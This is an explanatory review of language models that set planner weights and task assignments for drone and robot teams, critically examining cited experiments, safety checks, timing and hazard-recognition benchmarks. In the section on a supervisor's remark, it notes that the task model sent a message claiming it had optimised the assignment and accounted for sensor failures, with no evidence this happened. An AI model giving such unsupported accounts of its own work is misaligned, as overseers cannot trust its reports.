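# Language models inside a robot team's optimisation loop: adjusting planner weights and task assignments safely

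## What does it mean to put a language model inside the optimisation loop?

A team of robots with a shared job, such as following vehicles or moving goods through a warehouse, usually depends on a planner, which is software that decides where each robot goes next by solving an optimisation problem. Engineers write that problem in advance by choosing the goals, the weight given to each goal, and the limits that no movement may break. In recent years some researchers have handed part of this work to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that answers a written prompt with text. Putting the LLM inside the optimisation loop means that, while the robots are moving, it receives a written description of their condition and nearby hazards and returns new weights for the goals or a new division of the tasks. The planner then solves the altered problem, the robots move, and the next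 description given to the LLM includes the outcome.

### Two drones, two vehicles and a danger zone

A planner might control two drones that follow two ground vehicles. One vehicle drives close to a danger zone, an area where a robot risks losing its sensing or communication. The planner has to decide which drone follows which vehicle and how each drone moves in the next fraction of a second.

The task assignment is a table showing which drones should follow which vehicles. It has a row for each drone and a column for each vehicle, with a 1 where that drone should follow that vehicle and a 0 elsewhere. To choose how the drones move, the planner scores candidate movements on the goals of tracking (how uncertain the team is about the vehicles' positions), energy and safety. It multiplies each score by an objective weight, which sets how much that goal counts against the others, and adds the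 results. The solver, a numerical program that takes the planner's problem as stated, looks for the movement with the lowest total.

The planner keeps some limits outside this sum as hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy whatever the weights. For example, a drone cannot exceed its top speed or fly through a wall. The edge of a danger zone is harder to treat this way, because if the team discovers the zone when a drone is already inside it, a hard constraint could leave the solver with no solution. Engineers can instead write the limit as a soft constraint, which a drone may violate for a penalty set by a weight. The amount of the violation is called the slack variable.

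A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the weight does. Suppose the vehicle has driven 4 metres past the edge of the zone, and the drone may follow it in by *s* metres, where *s* is the slack variable. Let the tracking error be the squared distance still left to the vehicle, and let each metre inside the zone cost *w*. The solver then minimises

(4 − *s*)² + *w* · *s*, with *s* ≥ 0.

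The minimum lies at *s* = 4 − *w*/2, or at zero once *w* reaches 8. With a weight of 2 the drone flies 3 metres into the zone, with a weight of 6 it flies in 1 metre, and with a weight of 8 it stays outside. The solver works correctly in all three cases. Only *w* has changed, and a language model can set a weight like this.

Many planners look more than one movement ahead. In model predictive control (MPC), the planner works out a short series of movements, carries out the first, and solves the whole problem again from the new position. The drone example follows a system described in *Hierarchical LLMs In-the-loop Optimization* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024), in which one LLM sets the weights and another assigns the tasks. That system's planner looks only one step ahead, so it is a simpler relative of MPC.

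### Where a language model can enter

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a preprint survey of LLMs in control systems, orders the models' possible roles by their distance from the motors: design before use, supervision, planning, and direct control.

Design before use keeps the LLM furthest from the running optimisation loop. The LLM writes or rewrites part of the planner while the robots stand still, and engineers check the result before any robot depends on it. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave LLM coding agents a general warehouse planner and let them specialise it for one site with 100 robots. In simulation, the fleet's task completion rate rose by 22–60%. A validator checked every joint move for collisions, so bad code could slow the warehouse down but could not cause a collision in an executed plan. Human reviewers still found faults that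 the score did not reflect. For example, one new routine could run for 880 milliseconds and then give the main calculation a full second, although the whole call was limited to one second.

An LLM that works while the robots do forms a supervisory layer, a slow component that changes the settings of a fast controller without issuing motor commands. In the drone example, it might raise the weight on the danger zone after one drone has lost its camera, and the solver would then recalculate the flight path. In Du and Chan's general model, the controller keeps the last settings until a new answer arrives. If an answer is late or fails, the drones therefore keep flying on old settings, which may no longer suit the situation.

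In planning and coordination, the LLM supplies a larger piece of the plan, such as a sequence of subtasks or a route. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026) had LLMs propose routes for two vehicles in a driving simulator. In one version, each vehicle had its own LLM. A geometric checker turned the proposals into timed paths, checked whether the vehicles would come within 7 metres of each other, and sent the place and time of any conflict back to the LLM concerned, which then proposed another route. Completing the routes without collisions became harder as the number of places to visit rose from two to nine. The team tested two robots together only in simulation; on real hardware, they flew a single small drone.

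Task assignment falls between supervision and planning. The LLM outputs a small table that looks like any other setting, but it determines each robot's task.

In direct control, there is no planner between the LLM and the robot. The usual form is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Du and Chan's main example is RT-2.

### Why guarantees weaken closer to the motors

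Du and Chan's central claim is that guarantees weaken as an LLM is coupled more tightly to the fast control loop. They sort the field into three categories on this basis. Category A covers design before use, where strong guarantees still hold. Category B covers supervision and most planning, where the stability of the inner controller can still be guaranteed. In Category C, the LLM drives the actions itself, and any guarantees are weak or rest on experience alone.

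Safety depends on how much time there is to check the model's answer and on what stands between that answer and the motors. When the model writes a program offline, engineers can examine it for days and discard it at no risk to the robots, and the classical proofs apply to it as they would to a program written by a person. When the model changes a weight while the robots are operating, there is no time for such checks, but a conventional controller with known properties still computes the command. Under direct control, that controller is gone too, and protection has to come from outside, for instance from a safety filter, which alters a command only as far as needed to keep the robot within a safe set of states. LLMs also bring difficulties of their own. The same prompt can produce different answers, a wrong answer can look plausible, and an answer typically takes seconds or longer, while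 an inner control loop works in milliseconds.

This reasoning is sound, but the survey offers less evidence for it than its wording implies. Du and Chan write that guarantees weaken "monotonically" along this scale, and they illustrate the point with three systems: LLM4PLC, which generates code for industrial controllers offline; SayCan, which chooses skills for a robot to carry out; and RT-2. Three chosen examples cannot establish a trend across a literature. SayCan also fits awkwardly in its place on the scale, because the survey credits it with runtime assurance, yet by the survey's own account the component that screens the LLM's proposals is a learned value function, which estimates which skills the robot can carry out. That estimate can be wrong, and it does not show that a skill is safe. Two of the works that Du and Chan cite appear in both Category B and Category C, so the line between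 planning and direct control is less firm than the scheme suggests.

Category A has a similar gap between label and practice. Du and Chan describe its products as fully verified before they reach the physical system. In the warehouse case, verification meant a collision check, repeated simulation and human review. These checks are substantial, but they don't prove that the new planner will always respond in time.

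For a robot team, however, the main limitation is in Category B. The guarantee that still holds there is that the inner controller keeps the drone stable in the air and on the path that the solver computes. It does not cover the drone's distance from the danger zone if that distance is a soft constraint and the LLM sets the penalty for violating it. Du and Chan call their own stability argument "a design template, not a theorem", and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

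### Why researchers kept the solver

Wu and colleagues chose to keep the solver rather than ask the LLM where each robot should go, partly because three studies from 2024 had discouraging results.

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024), in *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could move several robots across a grid to their goals without collisions. The LLM chose one step at a time for the whole team, and a simple program reported any collision so that the LLM could correct the step. On an empty 8-by-8 grid, this worked in all five scenarios with eight robots. On a larger map divided into rooms, it worked in all five scenarios with two robots but in only one of five with eight. In a maze it never worked, even with two robots. In 77% of the failures, the robots began to move back and forth in one area. The LLM also could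 not reliably tell whether a list of coordinates contained the same pair twice, which is how a collision appears in text.

Results were no better for keeping a formation. *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which each of five simulated robots had its own copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the group was asked to form a circle at a set spacing. In nearly 60% of the tests, the robots gathered at a single point instead.

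Huang, Shi and Sukhatme (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Robot Routing?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that search for routes. Only 28% of first attempts gave a feasible route. Debugging and self-checking raised this to 71.5%, but the feasible routes scored on average 34–39% worse than the optimum found by a conventional solver. The LLM's self-checking tests were also unreliable, rejecting 75 of 249 correct solutions and accepting 6 of 40 incorrect ones.

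These results are out of date, since newer models have long replaced the ones tested. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports a major shift in symbolic planning, where the task is to find a valid sequence of actions rather than a path through space. Just two years earlier, LLMs could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two standard domains, while the better of two classical planners solved 22 in one domain and 31 in the other within a limit of 300 seconds. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had picked problems that strain classical planners. Models have also improved at mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes when it could reason at medium length before answering, and 15 without that reasoning.

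There is less evidence on several robots sharing a space, and the results are weaker. In *MASTraceBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B, an open model far from the frontier, write complete plans for robot teams on 157 grid maps. About 70% of the robots reached their goals. The best method of combining several LLM agents raised this to 79% but used more than eight times as much text. These percentages count robots rather than solved scenarios, so they do not show whether results have improved since the 2024 grid tests. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), the models showed some early ability to coordinate but generally struggled when each agent could see and communicate only locally. Tang and colleagues still write in 2026 that LLMs fail at the original path-finding problem, but they cite only the 2024 study for this. Rerunning the room and maze maps with a current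 frontier model would be more informative than citing that study again.

The case for using a solver therefore rests less on the incompetence of LLMs than it did, and more on their slowness. GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds per symbolic problem, which is acceptable before a mission but too slow for a drone that needs a new movement several times a second. In the simulated flocks of *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025), 30 trials with three agents took 3.5 seconds with the classic rules and 1,054 seconds with an LLM. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) found that, on robot problems that combine task planning with motion planning, methods without an LLM succeeded more often overall, and most of the failures were time-outs. Having an LLM write a faster substitute for the solver is also difficult. On large problems in *FrontierOR* (2026), the strongest model's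 first attempts reached only 39% on a measure of quality and speed against a commercial solver. Any solution a solver finds also meets the hard constraints, which no LLM can guarantee on its own.

### What the arrangement promises

Adding a language model to the loop is meant to bring in judgement about unforeseen conditions while keeping the solver. Engineers can write equations only for hazards they have thought of. Real danger zones may move, change shape or do more damage than the engineers assumed, and weights chosen under those assumptions then work poorly. An LLM can read a plain-language description of such a change and adjust the weights, even if no engineer wrote a rule for that case.

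A related hope is that an LLM can translate a human supervisor's remarks into changes to the planner. The supervisor watches the team and can comment, correct, approve or stop, but does not steer each robot. Wu and colleagues point out that this person is often not an expert. Such supervisors can see that something is wrong and offer a vague suggestion, but they usually cannot adjust a mathematical model, and following many robots, targets and hazards at once can overwhelm even someone who could. For example, an LLM can turn a remark that a zone is worse than expected into a higher weight on staying out of it.

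Both hopes are limited because the LLM can change only the settings that the planner exposes, which in the example are three weights and a table with four entries. If fog covers the road and no term in the planner's problem concerns visibility, the LLM can at most raise the weight on tracking so that the drones fly closer to the vehicles. It can respond even in this way only if a person or sensor reports the fog in the text it receives.

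## How does a language model steer drones that track targets through danger zones?

In Wu and colleagues' system, the task LLM assigns targets to the drones and the action LLM sets the planner's weights. The work first appeared in 2024, and a revised version followed at an IEEE symposium on multi-robot systems in Singapore in December 2025. The planner itself produces much of the behaviour that keeps the drones away from hazards, and several of the same researchers had developed it earlier without an LLM.

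### The planner before the language models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguished two kinds of danger zone in *Multi-Robot Target Tracking with Sensing and Communication Danger Zones*. A sensing zone can disable a drone's camera or other sensors once the drone comes within a fixed radius of the source. A communication zone surrounds a jammer, and its reach depends on the team's formation. A drone is at risk if its distance to the jammer is less than a set fraction of its distance to its farthest teammate. If the fraction is one half, the danger begins 2 metres from the jammer when that teammate is 4 metres away, and 1 metre from the jammer when the teammate is 2 metres away. In simulations with four drones and two targets, the drones flew in close pairs for this reason.

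In this version the team knew roughly where the sources were. The planner described each source's position by a normal distribution and kept the probability of a drone being inside the zone below a limit ε, a condition that engineers call a chance constraint. No simple formula gives that probability exactly, so the planner replaced the circular zone with a half-plane that contains it, which overstates the risk. For a drone at distance *d* from the most likely centre of a sensing zone with radius *r*, the condition then becomes

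*d* − *r* ≥ *z*(ε) · σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the centre's position along the line to the drone, and *z*(ε), which comes from the normal distribution, is 0.84 for ε = 0.2 and 1.64 for ε = 0.05. In one of the simulated settings, the radius was 2, the variance was 0.05 and ε was 0.2, so a drone had to stay at least 2.19 units from the likely centre. With ε = 0.05, the distance would rise to 2.37.

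These were hard constraints, and the planner had only two weights, a constant one on tracking error and a constant one on control effort. In flight, imprecise positioning occasionally put a drone inside a zone, which left the solver with no solution. Liu and colleagues therefore added an escape step outside the optimisation that pushed the drone once, away from the likely centre of the zone, before normal planning resumed.

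A few months later, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient Multi-Robot Target Tracking with Sensing and Communication Danger Zones*, turned the zone limits into soft constraints. They also dropped the assumption that the team knows the zones in advance. In their planner, the drones discover a zone only when an attack from it hits one of them. At every step the solver minimises

*w*₁ · (tracking error) + *w*₂ · (control effort) + *w*₃ · (sum of ν) + *w*₄ · (sum of ξ),

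where ν is the slack for sensing zones and ξ the slack for communication zones. These are the four terms whose weights the action LLM later came to adjust.

To compute the tracking error, the team estimates each target's position with a Kalman filter, which combines a model of the target's motion with noisy measurements and computes how uncertain the estimate is. For each candidate movement, the planner predicts the sum of the variances of the estimated coordinates (the trace of the covariance matrix) after the next round of measurements. Measurement noise is modelled as growing exponentially with distance, so positions near the targets score better.

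Control effort is the size of the movement command. The slack ν is the distance by which a drone falls short of the required clearance. In the example above, with ε = 0.2, a drone 1.69 units from the likely centre has a slack of 0.5 and adds 0.5 · *w*₃ to the total. The weights *w*₃ and *w*₄ are therefore safety settings as much as tuning parameters. Li and colleagues chose them by experience.

The planner also has rules for what happens after an attack. A drone that loses its sensors warns its teammates immediately. A drone that loses its radio can't report the zone until it has left, so it flies out alone, tracking with its own sensors on the way. If a drone loses both, the planner drops the tracking term and gets the drone out with as little effort as possible. Li and colleagues compared the planner with a version that did not react to attacks. They ran one scenario, with two drones, two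 targets and one sensing zone, ten times. In the version that did not react, both drones lost their measurements and then stopped moving, and the uncertainty about the targets grew out of control. The full planner kept tracking accurately.

### Two models at two speeds

Wu and colleagues treat the job as a two-level problem. The outer level is the task assignment, written as a matrix *A*. The inner level is a search for the best next movement, with that matrix and the four weights held fixed.

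The researchers call this bi-level optimisation. The term fits the inner level exactly, because a solver minimises a stated function, but it fits the outer level more loosely. There, the task LLM proposes an assignment and a program checks that it is allowed, without comparing its score with the scores of other assignments.

The task LLM's prompt contains data on the robots and their surroundings, the constraints on a valid assignment, and the required answer format. In the hardware experiments it also included the states of the robots and the environment over the previous five steps, because an assignment has to hold for some time. The action LLM works with a shorter horizon. Its prompt tells it to act as an optimiser with several objectives, describes the four terms in plain words, and gives the current status of the robots, targets and environment, along with the last weights. The LLM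 must return a list of four numbers. The prompt shows the situation under the present weights but not how earlier weights performed. Any comment from a human supervisor is added as an extra line.

If an attack disables one drone's camera, the next status text includes the failure and the zone's position. The action LLM might then raise *w*₃, and the task LLM, when it next runs, might reassign the damaged drone's target to another drone whose camera still works.

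In simulation, the action LLM ran every two to three planner steps and the task LLM every eight to ten, so a 300-step run produced 100 to 150 sets of weights and at least 30 assignments. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, LLaMA-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since replaced. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, to zero. They capped each answer at 50 × (average capacity + 2) tokens, or word pieces, where a drone's capacity is the number of targets it can track. An average capacity of three gives a cap of 250 tokens, but they allowed GPT-4o more because it wrote longer answers.

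### What the checks let through

Before an answer reaches the planner, a program tests whether it has the right format and contains usable numbers. An assignment must then pass a second test, which computes

β(*A*) = Σᵢ max(0, *row*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) + Σⱼ max(0, 1 − *column*ⱼ).

The first sum runs over the drones. For each drone, *row* is the number of targets in its row and *c* is its capacity, so the sum counts every target beyond a drone's capacity. The second sum runs over the targets and counts each one that no drone follows. The planner may use the assignment only if β is zero.

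Take two drones that can each track two targets, and suppose the task LLM returns this assignment for four targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Drone B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |

Drone A has one target too many, which adds 1 to β. Drone B is within its capacity and adds nothing. Targets 1, 2 and 3 each have at least one drone, but target 4 has none, which adds another 1. So β = 2, and the program rejects the table. If drone A takes targets 1 and 2 and drone B takes targets 3 and 4, every row total is 2, every column total is 1, and β = 0.

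The swapped version, in which drone A takes targets 3 and 4, also gives a β of zero, even if it sends both drones across a danger zone to reach targets that the other drone was already following. In fact, β is zero for all six ways to split the four targets evenly between the two drones. The formula doesn't include distances, danger zones or which drones still have working cameras. It rules out impossible assignments, and the LLM alone chooses among the possible ones.

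The researchers set upper and lower bounds on each weight, based on experience, and the program discards any answer outside them. This stops absurd values such as a negative penalty for entering a zone. The check is less strict than it looks, because the solver's answer depends only on the ratios between the weights, so doubling all four changes nothing. With hypothetical bounds of 1 and 10 on every weight, the ratio of *w*₃ to *w*₁ could still range from 0.1 to 10. Across that range, the drones' behaviour might vary from staying well clear of a sensing zone to following a target straight through it.

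When an answer fails a check, the system skips it and adjusts the next prompt. In the hardware experiments, it kept prompting the LLM until it got a valid answer. Retrying keeps bad numbers out of the solver, but the drones fly on old settings for longer. If the old settings assign a target to a drone whose camera has just failed, that target may have no working observer until the LLM produces a valid new assignment.

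Wu and colleagues tested how often the models gave valid answers. They gave four drones two, four or eight targets, with a capacity of three targets per drone, and placed two, four or eight danger zones in the environment. The action LLM's answers were valid 100% of the time with all four models. The task LLM also consistently produced feasible assignments, with or without examples in the prompt.

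These results are thin evidence for the researchers' claim that LLMs can adjust weights effectively. Any list of four numbers within the bounds counts as a valid answer, so a program that always returned the current weights unchanged would also score 100%. The evidence that LLMs can reassign tasks effectively is somewhat stronger, because a valid assignment has to respect both capacities and coverage. But even in the hardest case, four drones with room for twelve targets had only eight to cover, and a simple rule that assigns targets to the drones in turn would never fail.

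### From the simulator to real drones

The team flew the system indoors and outdoors, with two drones following two ground robots. Each ground robot carried a printed marker that the drones' downward-facing cameras recognised, and coloured disks on the ground represented the danger zones. A ground station sent each drone its next waypoints. The drone estimated its own position and computed its trajectory and control commands on board, which added another layer of conventional software between the planner and the motors.

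Wu and colleagues report these timings from a single trial:

| Part | How often it ran | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Task LLM | 0.05 Hz (every 20 s) | 1.36 s |
| Action LLM | 0.2 Hz (every 5 s) | 0.89 s |
| Optimiser | 10 Hz (every 0.1 s) | 0.0034 s |

The solver thus found about 50 solutions between one set of weights and the next. It completed about nine of them with the old weights while the action LLM was generating an answer. The LLM therefore cannot protect a drone in the first moments of an emergency. At 1 metre per second, a drone covers 5 metres between two weight updates, which is enough to enter and leave a small zone. Over that distance, its safety depends on the planner's constraints and the weights already in force.

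The action LLM intervened every two to three planner steps in simulation, but only about every 50 steps on the real drones. The simulated schedule could not have run in real time on this equipment. At ten steps per second, two to three steps last 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and the model took 0.89 seconds on average to answer. Any benefit in the simulations therefore came from an LLM that intervened far more often than the one supervising the real drones. The researchers report no comparison flights without the LLMs, so their results don't show how much of that benefit remained.

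All three parts had a 100% success rate in the trial. However, the task LLM makes one assignment every 20 seconds, so a five-minute flight contains only 15 of its answers, too few to reliably reveal a fault that occurs once in a hundred. Average response times also give little information about the slowest answers, which matter most when the situation is changing quickly.

### A supervisor's remark and a new assignment

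During the flights, the researchers typed comments like those a human supervisor might make. Some were about performance, such as a request that the robots be more aggressive or that one drone concentrate on one target. Others were about hazards, such as a warning that a sensing zone was doing more damage than assumed.

One comment was a question about why a drone seemed to be stuck. The optimisation can cause this because the tracking term has several local minima. The solver may settle on a movement that is better than all nearby alternatives but worse than a more distant one, so the drone stays where it is. Someone watching can quickly notice this, and changing the weights or targets may get the drone moving again.

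In the most detailed example, the task LLM had assigned both drones to track both targets. The supervisor remarked, "The robots do not seem to track the targets." The task LLM then assigned each drone a single target. It also sent the supervisor a message stating that it had optimised the assignment for the drones' capabilities and constraints and had taken sensor failures into account.

With two drones, two targets and a capacity of at least two each, the matrix has a 1 in every cell and β is zero, so the original assignment was valid and passed the automatic check. A person had to notice that the drones' behaviour had become ambiguous. The person's remark did not mention assignments, but the LLM still found a sensible change.

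It is harder to tell whether the new assignment was better, because Wu and colleagues give no tracking figures from before and after the change. With one drone per target, a single sensor failure now leaves a target without an observer, whereas before the other drone was also assigned to watch it. The LLM's message does not show that the assignment improved. No mathematical optimisation of the assignment took place, and a model can write such a message whether or not the considerations it lists influenced its answer.

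### How much the models added

The main evidence that the LLMs help is a simulated comparison of three set-ups, each with two drones and four targets. The targets moved in the same direction at different speeds past two sensing zones and one communication zone. The baseline used a fixed assignment and weights chosen by an expert. The second set-up added the LLMs, using GPT-4o, and the third also added occasional human comments.

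| | Accumulated tracking error | Sensing attacks | Communication attacks | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without LLMs | 120.08 | 31 | 11 | 17.53 m |
| With LLMs | 116.86 | 23 | 10 | 17.69 m |
| With LLMs and human comments | 100.98 | 19 | 7 | 18.55 m |

Every measure of tracking and risk improves from row to row, but the LLMs on their own improved tracking by less than 3%. The human comments brought 83% of the total reduction in tracking error. The LLMs alone account for eight of the twelve sensing attacks avoided, and the comments account for the other four. Communication attacks hardly changed until the comments were added. If these figures are reliable, GPT-4o on its own mainly made the team more careful around sensing zones.

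These figures may not be reliable, because Wu and colleagues give only one per table cell and don't report the number of runs or the spread. In the group's simulations, attacks are random events whose probability depends on a drone's position in the zone, so two runs with identical settings can produce different counts. If attacks were independent and the true rate were the same in both set-ups, single runs totalling 54 attacks would still split at least as unevenly as 31 and 23 about one time in three. A split at least as uneven as 31 and 19 would occur about one time in eight. But the attacks cluster, because a drone that lingers in a zone is exposed repeatedly, and this makes large gaps from chance alone more likely. The group already had a suitable procedure, since Li and colleagues had reported averages and standard deviations over ten tests for the planner without LLMs.

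The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of adaptive weights and adaptive assignments, because the baseline has neither and no set-up has only one. The fall in sensing attacks could therefore come from the action LLM, the task LLM, or both. Tracking is measured by the filter's own uncertainty, which can be low even when its estimates are wrong. For that reason, the group's earlier work also reported the error against the targets' true positions, but the table of results for the LLM system omits it.

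The human comments also make it unclear how much the LLM contributed beyond turning a request into numbers. The paper's example is "Focus more on tracking targets; The trace is not good." The person who wrote this knew which measure the experiment would use to judge the result and asked the LLM to improve it. An engineer with the same knowledge could have raised *w*₁ by hand, but none of the set-ups tested that. The experiment therefore shows only that a person and an LLM together did better than fixed settings.

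It is also odd that attacks fell after a comment of this kind, because raising the weight on tracking reduces the relative penalty for entering a zone and should lead to more attacks. The drones flew about 5% farther than with the LLMs alone, and perhaps a better assignment let them observe the targets from safer positions, or the drop may have been chance. Deciding between these explanations would require the weights that the model chose over time, or repeated runs. The figures do not support a strong reading of the paper's claim to demonstrate safe integration of LLMs, since the team with LLMs and no human help still suffered 33 attacks.

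### The same job done by a formula

The obvious missing competitor is an automatic tuner that uses no language. In August 2025, before the final version of the LLM paper appeared, a team that shared three authors with it published one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking*, adjust the same four weights with a single line of arithmetic. Each weight has a risky value and a safe value, and with *m* of *M* robots under attack the planner uses

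*w* = *w*(risky) − (*m*/*M*) · (*w*(risky) − *w*(safe)).

Suppose there are three drones and the weight on sensing zones ranges from 1 to 10. The weight is then 1 when no drone is under attack, 4 when one is, 7 when two are and 10 when all three are. The calculation takes almost no time, gives the same answer for the same situation, and cannot leave the range that the engineers chose. After a temporary failure, the whole team switches to very cautious weights for ten time steps, whatever the formula gives, to prevent a chain of failures. The planner can also widen the clearance around sensing zones.

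The 2025 planner also handles a drone whose radio has permanently failed. The drone stops tracking targets and circles the jammer's likely position, and its teammates infer the zone's centre and size from the circle they observe.

In simulations with three drones and three targets, this planner kept tracking through temporary and permanent failures. The results for the single-zone sensing scenarios are again averages over ten tests. These tests don't isolate the effect of the formula either, because the version that performed worse neither adjusted its weights nor shared the positions of the zones, and the lack of sharing alone could explain much of the difference. In a separate comparison with an older adaptive planner, Li and colleagues varied how much risk each method accepted. With three sensing zones, the team lasted all 600 steps only at the conservative setting, whichever method it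 used, so the setting mattered more to survival there than the choice of planner.

The formula has limits that an LLM might overcome. It counts both kinds of attack together, so a jammed radio raises the penalty for sensing zones as much as for communication zones. It also treats mild and severe zones the same and cannot take a supervisor's remarks into account. An engineer could fix the first fault without an LLM by counting the two kinds of attack separately. The better argument for an LLM is that it can use information that exists only in words, and the jump in tracking quality after the human comments fits that argument. Testing it would require many runs of the two-drone, four-target scenario, comparing the LLM with the formula and with a simple slider that lets the human supervisor choose between risky and safe weights.

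## Can a language model recognise and rank the hazards?

An LLM can set sensible weights only if it judges the hazards correctly. It must notice a hazard in camera images or other sensor data, recognise from general knowledge that it is dangerous, and weigh how far the mission should give way to avoid it. For example, it must recognise that smoke over a landing site is a reason not to land there, and weigh whether a drone should lose sight of its target to stay clear of the smoke.

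In Wu and colleagues' drone system, the LLMs mostly weigh hazards rather than identify them. The drones notice a danger zone when an attack from it hits them, and the prompt already describes such zones as dangerous. The flights therefore provide little evidence on whether an LLM would notice an unfamiliar hazard or recognise it as dangerous.

### Keeping escape routes open while the model answers

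*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that combines quick anomaly detection with slower judgement. It is designed for a single fast robot, such as a delivery drone.

An object detector first lists in words what the camera sees. A small language model turns that list into an embedding, a row of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The robot also carries embeddings of scenes from earlier, uneventful operation. In the simplest version, the monitor computes

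score = −max cos(current scene, stored scene),

where the maximum runs over all stored scenes and the cosine measures similarity. The score is high when nothing in the store resembles the current scene. An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold that 95% of the stored scenes stay below when the monitor compares each of them with the rest.

The alarm means only that a scene is unusual. During the real flights, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set it off. A larger LLM then reads the scene description and decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of several fallbacks, such as landing at another site. The detector and the embeddings flag unusual scenes, and the LLM determines whether they are dangerous. The LLM does little weighing because it can only choose from a short list.

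The drone keeps moving while the LLM generates its answer, and it could fly past the last point where it can turn. The MPC therefore plans a normal path and a path to each available fallback site. In ordinary flight, all these paths must share their first movement, so the drone can always reach at least one fallback site. After an alarm, the fallback paths must coincide for *K* steps, the longest the designers allow the LLM to take, so the drone can still reach whichever site the LLM picks. In practice, the drone slows down and descends while it waits. Sinha and colleagues prove that it reaches the chosen site within the planning horizon plus one step, provided that a solution existed at the start and the answer arrives within *K* steps. They do not specify what the robot should do if the answer is late.

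In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the LLM's chosen site every time. It did so in only 23% of cases with a planner that ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that looked for an escape only after the alarm. This is strong evidence for the planner, but it doesn't show how well the LLM chooses sites, because a flight counted as a success even if the LLM had chosen badly.

Sinha and colleagues separately tested the LLM's judgement on written air taxi scenes. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, GPT-4 caught 89% of the dangerous anomalies and raised a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 82% and raised a false alarm on 28%. But GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to respond to the real drone, and the simulated drone planned only 4 seconds ahead. The real flights used the less accurate GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds, about twice the delay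 assumed in the simulation.

The fast stage must also flag a hazard before the LLM can assess it. In a driving simulator, MPNet, the small embedding model used on the drone, flagged 69% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Mistral, a model about 64 times larger, flagged 95% at the same false-alarm rate but took 0.32 seconds per scene instead of 0.03. If MPNet's 69% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82% applied to the same hazards and their errors were independent, the two stages together would catch about 57%. This is only a rough illustration of how misses accumulate, because the two figures come from different settings.

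A 5% false alarm rate, at ten checks a second, would also mean an alarm every two seconds if successive frames were independent. Because successive frames are similar, the alarms would come in clusters, and each cluster would slow the drone. False alarms are more frequent in unfamiliar surroundings, rising from 5% to 57% when the monitor used image embeddings (CLIP) and its store held no scenes from the test routes. Most scenes that trigger alarms are probably harmless. If one unusual scene in a hundred were dangerous, GPT-4's error rates would produce about eleven needless fallbacks for every justified one.

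These 2024 models are all obsolete, but slow answers are still a problem. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried GPT-6 Luna as a safety checker for robot arms, and each check took about 20 seconds. They switched to decision models, which return a score for a fixed question instead of writing text. Their checker also looks at camera images, so its times are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the split between a quick check and a slower, more capable model is still in use.

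### What current models know about danger

The ASIMOV benchmarks from Google DeepMind test physical common sense more broadly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is based on injury reports from American hospitals. AI models turned these reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers.

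The written part tests only whether a model recognises danger, because the text already describes what the model would otherwise have to notice. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, picked the most likely injury from a few options in 92.3% of cases on average. They were right 88.7% of the time about whether an injury would be severe. Judging actions was harder. The best score was 74% on whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk, and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. An LLM that changes a planner's settings needs to be able to judge actions, because it has to predict the effects of its own changes.

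When the models had to identify the hazard from video instead of text, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The real gap may be wider, because Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios the raters disagreed on, and ambiguous hazards most need judgement. Smaller, faster versions of the models generally did worse, which is a problem for robots that need quick answers.

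Newer models have replaced all of these. Google reports gains in its robotics models, first in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) and then for a successor released in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the successor stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume only once the area was clear. It also claims that the model beats other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. These results come from the developer's own tests. Google DeepMind (2026) also released a further benchmark with the model, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model enforces safety limits on a robot's actions and asks a person when it is uncertain.

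The RoboRisk benchmark by Zhu and colleagues is a harder and more independent test. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot arm, and it scores the robot's actions rather than the model's text. In one task, the instruction is to put "the item on the left" into water. The item is a phone, so the model must identify it in the image before it can apply any knowledge about phones and water. Across six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the share of harmful runs ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%.

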